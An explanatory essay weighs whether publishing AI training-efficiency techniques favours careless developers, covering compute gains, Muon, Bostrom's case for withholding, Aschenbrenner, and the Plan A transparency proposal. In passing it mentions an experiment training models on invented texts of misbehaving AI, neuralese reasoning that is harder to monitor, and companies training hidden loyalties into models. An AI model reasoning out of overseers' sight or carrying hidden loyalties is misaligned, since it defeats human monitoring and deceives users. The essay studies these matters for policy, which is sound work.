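# Does publishing AI training-efficiency techniques favour careless developers?

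## What an efficiency technique is and what publishing one does

Developers train a language model by having computers process a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. All of this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on expensive chips. An efficiency technique is a method for reaching the same performance with less arithmetic.

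Researchers have published many such techniques, and anyone with chips and engineers can use them. Some developers test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back a release if they find any, while others do little testing and install weak safeguards. Cheaper training benefits all of them, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether publishing an efficiency technique favours the less careful ones.

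The stakes of publishing depend partly on how much these techniques contribute to AI progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, lists compute, algorithms and data as the inputs to progress at the frontier. It estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year.

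### Compute, gain and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware.) *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common rule of thumb: training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. One model in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a study of training methods at large scale, uses 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

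The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to calculate it. A developer trains a model with the technique on a compute budget C, measures its performance, and then estimates the budget C′ needed to match that performance without the technique. The gain is C′/C, assuming that the developer spends both budgets as well as possible.

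Suppose a developer has planned a training run for 10 million dollars, and a technique with a gain of 2 becomes available. The developer can now train the planned model for 5 million, or spend the full 10 million on a model that would have cost 20 million without the technique. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first the access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the second the performance effect, because every budget, including the largest, buys more performance.

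Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a gain of 2 has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the older method. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) contains an early version of the idea. It found that by 2019, training an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, took 44 times less compute. For the period to 2018, it multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

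For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The Epoch AI essay, which also counts better data and the later stages of training, gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with a range from 2 to 50, so the rate is quite uncertain. Some papers, such as *From AGI to ASI* (2026), use "effective compute" more broadly to include cheaper hardware and growing budgets as well. The narrower meaning is more useful for questions about publication, because publishing a technique can help other developers use it but doesn't increase their budgets.

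The gain from a technique depends partly on the test, so a single figure cannot fully describe it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model on human examples and preferences, improved instruction-following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Pilz and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, a hard metric such as the error in predicting text, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but capabilities may appear abruptly.

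Gains from separate techniques also tend not to multiply when the techniques are combined. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues combined a set of improvements to an LSTM, an older kind of language network. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

Finally, the gain from a technique can depend on the size of the training run. A scale-invariant gain is the same factor for every developer who uses the technique, while a scale-dependent gain is larger for developers who use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the architecture it displaced, grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the smaller changes they tested looked scale-invariant.

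### The main kinds of technique

An architecture technique changes the layout of the model. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, and a better one improves the model more with each pass. Lower number precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer digits, so the number of operations stays the same but each one uses fewer resources. The split between data and model size determines whether a fixed amount of compute goes to training a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Ho and colleagues calculate that one correction to this split, the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time.

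A reinforcement-learning recipe governs a later stage, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The recipe specifies which problems to use, how to score the attempts and how long to train. These recipes have probably mattered a great deal in recent years, but the size of their gain is hard to estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds no published work that cleanly shows how that gain changes with compute.

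Improving the training data also counts as an efficiency technique, and the Epoch AI essay suggests that it probably accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Unlike the other methods, distillation requires access to the stronger model as well as the recipe.

The optimiser Muon is an example of a published technique that other developers have used and refined. Jordan and colleagues described it in 2024. In tests in *Muon* (2025), it reached any given level of error with 48 to 52% of the FLOP that the standard optimiser, AdamW, required, about a twofold gain in efficiency. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* found that Muon matched or beat AdamW in runs of about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and that the result held with an 8-bit number format. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4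 models with Muon and published its version of the algorithm, step by step, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By September 2026 DeepSeek had a refinement of Muon, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites two other developers' models, GLM 5 and Kimi K3, as further evidence that the refinement works.

How much an adopter saves can depend on the task, the implementation and the tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon did better in every comparison where both had the same amount of data. But measured by wall-clock time, AdamW did better on language, because the reference version of Muon spent over half of the training time on the optimiser's own calculations. Poorly chosen settings also hurt Muon more than AdamW, so a team with little time for tuning may gain less.

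### Four kinds of openness

People discussing "openness" in AI often conflate several acts. Publishing a method means describing it well enough that a competent team can rebuild it. Publishing code provides a working version. Releasing weights provides the trained parameters, and therefore the finished model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Disclosing capability means telling outsiders how good one's models are, for example through test scores, without explaining how to build them.

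Publishing an insight, releasing code and releasing weights help different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that could not quite have found it themselves. Code helps weaker teams more, since strong teams can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights are most useful to those who cannot afford the training at all.

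Much of this debate goes back to Bostrom's 2017 essay *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and judges them separately. He thinks openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good. Openness about source code and science, and possibly about capability, worries him more because it could make the race to build advanced AI closer. *Unbundling AI Openness* similarly separates weights, training data, architecture and information about how a system performs, for the use of policymakers.

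The dispute over efficiency techniques concerns methods and code, but a release often includes model weights as well. Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, were released as open-weight models with detailed technical reports. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques for the main stage of training, drawn from those reports and the reports on the models' predecessors. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 techniques Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks even that share is inflated because developers tend to cite their own work. A developer can also release weights but keep the training recipe private, or publish a method without ever releasing a model that uses it.

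### Safety-focused and careless developers

"Safety-focused" and "careless" are the two ends of a scale. A developer's place on it depends on what the developer observably does: whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, what safeguards it builds against misuse, how well it protects its weights and research from theft, and whether it has shown that it will delay a model when something looks wrong.

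Few developers are entirely careful or entirely careless. A company may test its models thoroughly but guard their weights badly, or take care over one release and rush the next. Outsiders also can't see everything a company does, so any ranking of developers by care is partly guesswork. Bostrom uses the comparative "less careful developer", which is about as precise as the evidence usually allows.

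Whether a developer is careful or careless doesn't depend on its country or licence. A developer can test its models thoroughly before releasing the weights, or keep the weights private and skip the tests. Carelessness is different from malice. Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate attackers, but in an appendix they extend their reasoning to people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of avoiding its risks. Their examples include a biology laboratory with poor safety standards and a graduate student whose supposedly harmless computer worm spreads much further than he expected.

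### The parts of the question

Every developer who adopts an efficiency technique gains something from it, so publication favours careless developers only if they gain more than safety-focused ones. They could do so by coming closer to them in performance or by reaching a threshold of ability that they could not otherwise have afforded.

The gain also depends on what would have happened without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession: a developer might discover the technique independently, hear of it from others, or read it a few months later in another publication. One rough sign of how fast abilities spread is the release lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Bostrom also distinguishes a single developer's decision to be more open from a general rule that pushes all developers that way, and the two can have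 different effects.

The care taken by whoever gains also matters. If the developers who catch up test and protect their models about as well as the leaders do, we can infer little about safety from a smaller gap between them.

Publishing a technique may also change how the leading developers behave. A developer that would spend months testing with a comfortable lead may feel that it can't when a rival is close behind. In formal models of such races, the results depend heavily on decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. This effect can matter even if publishing does no other harm, since a leader might cut its own testing because of a rival that is just as careful.

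There are broadly three views on publishing efficiency techniques. One is that safety-focused developers should withhold theirs, because publication helps competitors catch up and removes the lead that would let safety-focused developers slow down. Another is that they should publish, because open methods help more people to study AI and defend against its misuse, and determined competitors would get the techniques anyway. The third, which rests largely on the model of Pilz and colleagues, is that the developers who can buy the most computing power stay ahead even when everyone has the same techniques.

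## The case for withholding efficiency techniques

Bostrom makes the most careful case for withholding in a 2017 essay about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He defines openness as releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. This definition covers more than efficiency techniques, but his argument applies to them directly.

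### How shared algorithms tighten a race

A developer can get well ahead of others through its algorithms, computing power or data. Bostrom reasons that if everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data can separate them. He therefore expects openness to leave more developers near the frontier, with smaller gaps between them.

A leading developer with rivals close behind can't easily pause. This is most serious if some safety work can't be done until the rest of the system exists. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test once the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do that work and still be first. With a two-month lead, it would have to skip the work or let a rival overtake it, and the rival might be less careful.

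Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. A safe AI might, for instance, run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could accept this until researchers found a more efficient method of control or the main developers agreed not to launch unsafe AI. In a close race, the slowdown could make the developer lose its lead.

Publishing these techniques also increases the number of developers who could build a dangerous system, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 14% with three developers and about 64% with twenty. Real developers watch and imitate one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the chance still tends to rise with the number of developers. A larger group would also find it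 harder to agree to hold back.

A toy model in Bostrom's notes suggests why small teams in particular gain from shared ideas. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k ideas with probability p^k. A team of n researchers who share their findings has found a given idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have found them all.

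Suppose r is 0.01, the period is five years and the team has ten people. If building the AI requires three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 525 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the three ideas are already public, the team is only about 8 times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power, which matters relatively more once everyone has the same ideas. He concludes that openness could help either small groups or established powers, depending on whether ideas or hardware is the bottleneck.

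Openness may also speed up AI progress as a whole, which would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expects capability research to gain more than safety research, because safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway. He adds that safety work may be harder to divide among many scattered contributors, so having more of them would help it less. But he expects a marginal increase in openness to have only a modest effect on speed, so he doesn't put much weight on this concern and worries mainly about a closer race between developers.

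### Sutskever's email

Some of this reasoning was already circulating when OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015 and promised to make its work available to everyone. Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests gives Dr. Amoral the advantage. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the system while Dr. Good is still testing. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon an AI is run.

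Alexander said that this depends on there being a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from fairly weak to far beyond human ability in a very short time, and on such a system being difficult to control. He accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has a real benefit, because nobody can gain too much power by being the only one with AI.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent the essay to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied to Musk with a summary of the essay's worry. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from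 court documents in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Sutskever then proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

The person Sutskever described already has the hardware and lacks only the science. This worry is narrower than Bostrom's about a large pool of competitors, because publishing a method would matter mainly if some rich and careless developer lacked it. Sutskever also argued for sharing everything in the short and perhaps medium term because it helped with recruitment.

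The email is good evidence of what OpenAI's founders thought, but it is only two paragraphs long and gives no argument for its assumptions. OpenAI (2024) published an excerpt to show that Musk, who was by then suing the company, had agreed that its mission didn't require open-sourcing advanced AI. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Keeping a technique secret protects profits as well as any safety lead, so outsiders can infer little about a company's motives from its secrecy alone.

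### Algorithmic secrets as a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that algorithms were improving compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. At that rate, two years of progress are equivalent to having about 10 times as much computing power, and four years to about 100 times. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, with an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

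He suggested that American restrictions on chip exports had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers. By his figures, one year's worth of leaked algorithms would be enough to offset that increase.

Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it gives time for safety work. When AI is improving fastest, a project with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. He thinks a lead of only one or two months would leave no room to get safety right. This is close to Bostrom's example of a six-month pause, except that the careful developer is an American project and the rival is the Chinese state.

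He worried mainly about theft and careless talk, since by his account the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances. He thought earlier publication of methods such as mixture-of-experts models and the Chinchilla rule helped explain why open models were fairly good. He expected open models to fall much further behind once new methods stayed private.

Withholding a technique can preserve a lead only if the technique stays secret. Aschenbrenner described security at the laboratories as very poor, with thousands of people able to see the most important secrets. He thought this was fixable because perhaps only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage for years even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

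He also cited the development of the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. According to Aschenbrenner, the German project had no published result to check this against, so it made the decisive mistake of turning to heavy water.

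The example shows how withholding a single result might matter a great deal. But withholding worked there because Bothe made a mistake and nobody else published the correct figure. It would be much harder to protect an efficiency technique this way if several laboratories were about to find it, or if a competent team could confirm it with a few small training runs.

The national version of the argument also assumes that the leading country would use its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it to do so. They agree with Aschenbrenner that a close race is dangerous, but they see the pursuit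 of a national lead as part of the cause.

### Methods that nobody can recall

A developer can't take back a technique after publishing it, so withholding it preserves the choice to publish later. Bostrom argues similarly that if a project can move from closed to open more easily than the reverse, starting open may give up a valuable option. Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI could stop publishing whenever it liked, but anything it had already released would remain available to everyone.

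The case for withholding efficiency techniques is stronger if cheaper training makes AI harder to regulate. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) points out that governments can monitor powerful AI fairly easily as long as building it takes huge data centres. Rules such as the EU's AI Act use training-compute thresholds to help decide which models need extra scrutiny. As methods improve, training runs below those thresholds may produce dangerous abilities.

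Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability could fall about a thousandfold in five years. By 2029, training a model as capable as the best of 2024 would then cost no more than a family car. Better algorithms alone may not cut costs that fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that they halve the compute needed every eight months, which would reduce it about 180-fold in five years. Kembery also warns that progress could level off.

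Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest by proposing to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that more breakthroughs could make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. If ordinary consumer hardware were enough to build it, preventing it would require much more intrusive measures, which would fail sooner. They guess that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations.

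Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, and they would ban efficiency research as well as its publication. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on careful developers being ahead. A safety-focused laboratory that kept a technique secret but used it to train a stronger model would still be doing what they want to prevent.

More recently, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and that commercial incentives can make the risks worse through a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, a great deal depends on what safeguards they use, how they test, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Slowing down isn't the same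 as keeping methods secret, but his argument supports two assumptions behind withholding, that safety work takes time and that developers' choices affect the risk.

### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom expects openness in AI research to do more good than harm in the short term, and he doesn't conclude that the research should always be secret. He reasons that openness lets more people use existing methods at little cost, and that AI has valuable uses in medicine, transport and science. He also thinks a developer who voluntarily publishes more basic research would plausibly speed up progress, with positive effects in the short and medium term.

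The case for withholding also depends on timing. If the dangerous stage is still far off, today's techniques may have spread widely by then even if developers don't publish them, and withholding them would give up the benefits of publication without preserving anyone's lead. A project might therefore start open and close later, much as Sutskever proposed. But a developer who keeps the right to close can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. Such a promise could make the race safer, because rivals who expect to share the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety.

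Openness also makes it less likely that a small group captures the future. Bostrom takes this benefit seriously, though he thinks its value depends on whose preferences would otherwise prevail. He weighs it against the danger of a world with many independent powers. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, having more actors makes it more likely that one of them will use it, and harder for them all to agree on restraint. He tentatively concludes that the political effects of a closer race are negative on balance if the aim is to minimise the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

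Others worry more about concentrated power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* rejects its author's earlier view that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI, or human-level general AI, first. It predicts that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power. As a compromise, it proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting outside scientists study their safety, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. Similarly, a laboratory could keep its efficiency techniques private and still publish its safety research and test results.

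### The argument in premises

The case for withholding has several steps, and most of them are claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. Some of the developers who would gain from publication are less careful than the leaders. This is empirical.
2. Publication gives them a technique that they wouldn't otherwise have had soon. This is empirical, and the answer may differ from one technique to another.
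3. The technique brings them closer to the leaders, or lets them reach a dangerous ability that they couldn't otherwise have afforded. This is empirical, and it depends on how much compute they have.
4. Some important safety measures take time or reduce performance. This is empirical, though for future systems it is partly a forecast.
5. A leader with a shorter lead will do less of this safety work. This is empirical, and formal models of races can help to show when it would hold.
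6. The more developers can build a dangerous system, the more likely it is that one will do so without adequate safeguards. This is partly a matter of probability, but the size of the effect is empirical.
7. Nobody can recall a published technique, while a developer can publish a withheld one later. This is true almost by definition, but its practical importance depends on whether secrets last, which is empirical.
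8. The expected harm outweighs what publication would have achieved, including faster progress on useful applications and less concentrated power. This is partly empirical and partly a value judgement.

A shorter lead for the top developer and a larger pool of capable developers are separate reasons for concern. A technique might bring a dangerous ability within reach of many small developers without threatening the leader's position, or it might help a close rival without adding anyone to the pool.

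## The case for publishing efficiency techniques

People who favour publishing efficiency techniques often worry about the same dangers as people who oppose publication. Some argue that cheaper training helps safety researchers outside the large companies. Others argue that nobody can properly regulate or trust research they can't see, or that secrecy leaves too much power with a few companies and governments. These arguments rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

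### Cheaper experiments for safety researchers

To find out why a model misbehaves, a safety researcher may need to train several versions of it from scratch, changing one thing each time. Most people with the expertise to do this are outside the leading companies, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a 2026 document by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. They are in universities, nonprofits and companies behind the frontier, and few of them can spend as much on training as a leading company.

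*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on a scale that some of these researchers could afford. It tested whether a model learns to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. The experiment used four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of text. One version's training data excluded most discussion of AI but kept basic knowledge about it. Another version's data included invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total. The paper concludes that writing about AI can be self-fulfilling, because the text about AI that a model is trained on affects how it behaves.

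Training each version on another 50 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, each version would cost about $32,000 and all four about $126,000, before salaries, failed runs and testing. With a technique whose gain is 2, the same money would pay for eight versions, or for a check on whether the result holds in a larger model.

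The team relied heavily on other people's published work, taking most of its text from DCLM, a public dataset, and following other groups' descriptions of how to run the second stage of training. Because all of this was already public, the study shows the value of a stock of open methods but is weaker evidence of what researchers would lose if companies withheld their newest ones. Access to data is also a constraint. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, describes a mass reduction in open data as a crucial factor that has held back fully open research.

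Bostrom points out that safety researchers already share most of their work, which is a good reason to expect little benefit from asking them to share more. But they also need optimisers, data recipes and other methods that come from capability research, so they can still benefit from openness about those. Bostrom may be right that capability research gains more from this openness, since capability researchers would use the same techniques and have far more money to spend on training.

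More efficient training also improves the leading models. Suppose a university group can afford 10²² FLOP and a leading company can afford 10²⁶. If both adopt a technique that doubles their effective compute, the company still has 10,000 times as much. The university can build a better model, but the systems it most wants to understand have improved too.

How much cheaper training helps safety research depends on the experiment. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear in any model above a certain level of ability, and a technique that makes that level cheaper to reach lets more people study them. Other kinds may appear only in the most capable models, and then researchers need access to those models more than they need a cheaper way to train a small one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends structured access, in which a developer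 lets researchers and auditors work with a model on controlled terms. The paper is about whether to release weights, but a company could use the same approach to support safety research while keeping its efficiency techniques private.

Structured access would be a good substitute for some purposes. It wouldn't have been enough for *Alignment Pretraining*, which required changing the model's training data from the beginning. Structured access also lets the company control what outsiders can see and what they can say about it.

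### What auditors can't ask

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems from outside the companies that build them. In May 2026 METR published a report on the risk of people losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes what it was like to collect the information for it.

METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make, then write questions that were obviously relevant to the risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in "neuralese", an internal form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it couldn't ask open questions, such as how a company trained its models, that might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they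 liked.

For several months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many points the group had missed. In a separate exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's systems from the inside. According to a footnote in *Total research transparency would be nice*, he had to hide how the test was going from his own manager during meetings.

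This is one organisation's experience, but it is first-hand, and it shows how secrecy about training methods can also hide dangers. An auditor needs to know about a new architecture to judge whether it makes a model harder to monitor, but the company may want to keep that architecture secret from competitors.

### Plan A

Cotra was writing about a much more open system, which the AI Futures Project had just proposed in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group had become well known for *AI 2027*, which forecast a bad outcome. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

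In Plan A, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI jointly. Each government regulates its own companies, and each can check what is happening in the other's data centres. Under "total research transparency", nearly all research at the frontier is also open to the public. Companies still own their data centres, but they do all training and experiments in special ones that record what happens inside. *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out who could see what:

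| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, internal activations, some datasets and some training settings | Nobody directly, including the company's own researchers |
| Code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems | Researchers at the site, and members of the public on request |
| A record of everything that enters or leaves the research data centres | Everyone |
| Experiments on frontier models | Anyone who buys computing time there |

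The data centres would limit outgoing information to about a megabyte per second to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. The public would bid for a share of that capacity, and a copy of everything sent out would go into a free database. Algorithms are small enough to send out easily under this limit, so almost all efficiency techniques would become public at once.

The AI Futures Project treats this exposure as a real drawback, because a country could use the techniques in a secret project that broke the agreement. It made a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects. That estimate falls to 47% if researchers work inside a security boundary and the public sees only edited reports, and to about 14% if researchers and auditors have to stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. The group says it has no security expertise and would welcome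 better estimates.

It still argues for full transparency, on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger worry than secret projects. Governments would have to decide which methods to ban and which safety arguments to accept. If research is secret, the only experts who know enough to advise them work for the companies, which have an obvious conflict of interest. Publishing it lets academics and rival companies check the evidence. It also makes cheating harder, since a company trying to hide a forbidden training run can't predict what thousands of outsiders will look for. Without such checks, each government would have to trust the other or rely on its own spies.

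Most of these benefits come from seeing how companies train their models, and the release of efficiency techniques is largely a side effect. But the group also thinks that publishing the techniques would itself slow the race. Companies now compete to find better algorithms because secret ones give them an advantage. If everyone saw a new method immediately, a company would have less reason to develop one that made its models harder to monitor, such as neuralese, because it would be accepting the danger for a benefit its competitors would share.

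This doesn't conflict much with Bostrom's worry about a closer race, because Plan A also limits how fast anyone may go. If its rivals have to slow down too, a leader doesn't need a secret advantage to have time for safety work.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory, objected that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to invent the remaining techniques. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group agreed but called this "a feature, not a bug", since it wants algorithmic progress to slow down. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement of the scenario, thought the group had overstated the effect because the first company to use a method would still have an advantage.

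### What would have to be in place

Plan A depends on controlling computing power. The two countries would have to find nearly all existing AI chips, direct new ones to approved data centres and let each other's inspectors in. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects the countries to find about 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A leaked technique would be less dangerous under the plan because a secret project would have few chips to use it on.

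But efficiency techniques can undermine the same arrangement. Alexander points out that once the kind of hardware universities own can train a dangerous AI, neither country can verify that the other is keeping the agreement. This is why Plan A also limits the discovery of new algorithms. If developers published every technique but kept finding new ones at today's rate, the world would reach that point sooner.

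A company that publishes its techniques today has none of these protections. Its rivals can use the techniques without revealing anything in return, and nobody limits how much computing power they use. Plan A is therefore a good argument for publishing under a joint agreement, but a much weaker one for a single company publishing alone. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

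If an agreement collapsed, nobody could take back the methods published under it. Commenters on the announcement raised this, and one added that people might use new techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. The group's main answer is that good ideas are easy to memorise and very hard to keep secret, so it would rather prevent dangerous ones from being discovered. This is reasonable for future techniques if the limits work, but it does less about models that people have already downloaded, which are outside the approved data centres.

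Seeing a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with it. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice immediately. Many worry because developers test a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. The two presidents argue and threaten each other, then agree to a ban. Meanwhile, the early results are public, and the scenario describes continual learning as "a huge gift" to any secret project.

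*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. Its author doubts that either country would sign an agreement that left so much to bargaining and threats. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had considered adding more structure and would gladly adopt a better proposal, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one.

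Cotra supports total research transparency but doesn't expect to get it, because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects that outside auditors will have to do most of the checking, with more access than they have now. Their audits would catch some hidden dangers without making efficiency techniques public, although she warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust AI systems.

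### Secrecy and power

Some supporters of openness worry less about accidents than about who will control AI. The AI Futures Project expects power to come increasingly from controlling the best systems. A subscription gives customers little of that power, because the company can make its model refuse requests or train hidden loyalties into it, and a government can quietly order the company to do so. If many companies in different countries had similarly good AI, people could switch to another supplier or use a foreign system to check what their own government told them. Publishing the main algorithms would help companies that are behind catch up.

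Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a related case for owning AI models. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, traces its origins to one company's attempt to control access to the web, and sees the same thing happening with AI. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. The people involved own their models, so they don't depend on a distant company to keep a service running.

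Lambert argues that open models promote education, innovation and competition, and that the United States needs to invest in them to keep up with China in basic research. He also expects open models to keep performing worse than closed ones. If he is right, open models can give many more people a useful alternative without giving them a system as powerful as the best closed models.

These arguments are mostly about weights. Mozilla calls a model "open" if people can download it, and found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A hospital or small business that wants to control its own AI may need only the finished model. Published efficiency techniques matter more to a group that can train its own model, such as the Swiss public consortium that used public supercomputers to build a national model and released its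 weights, data and code.

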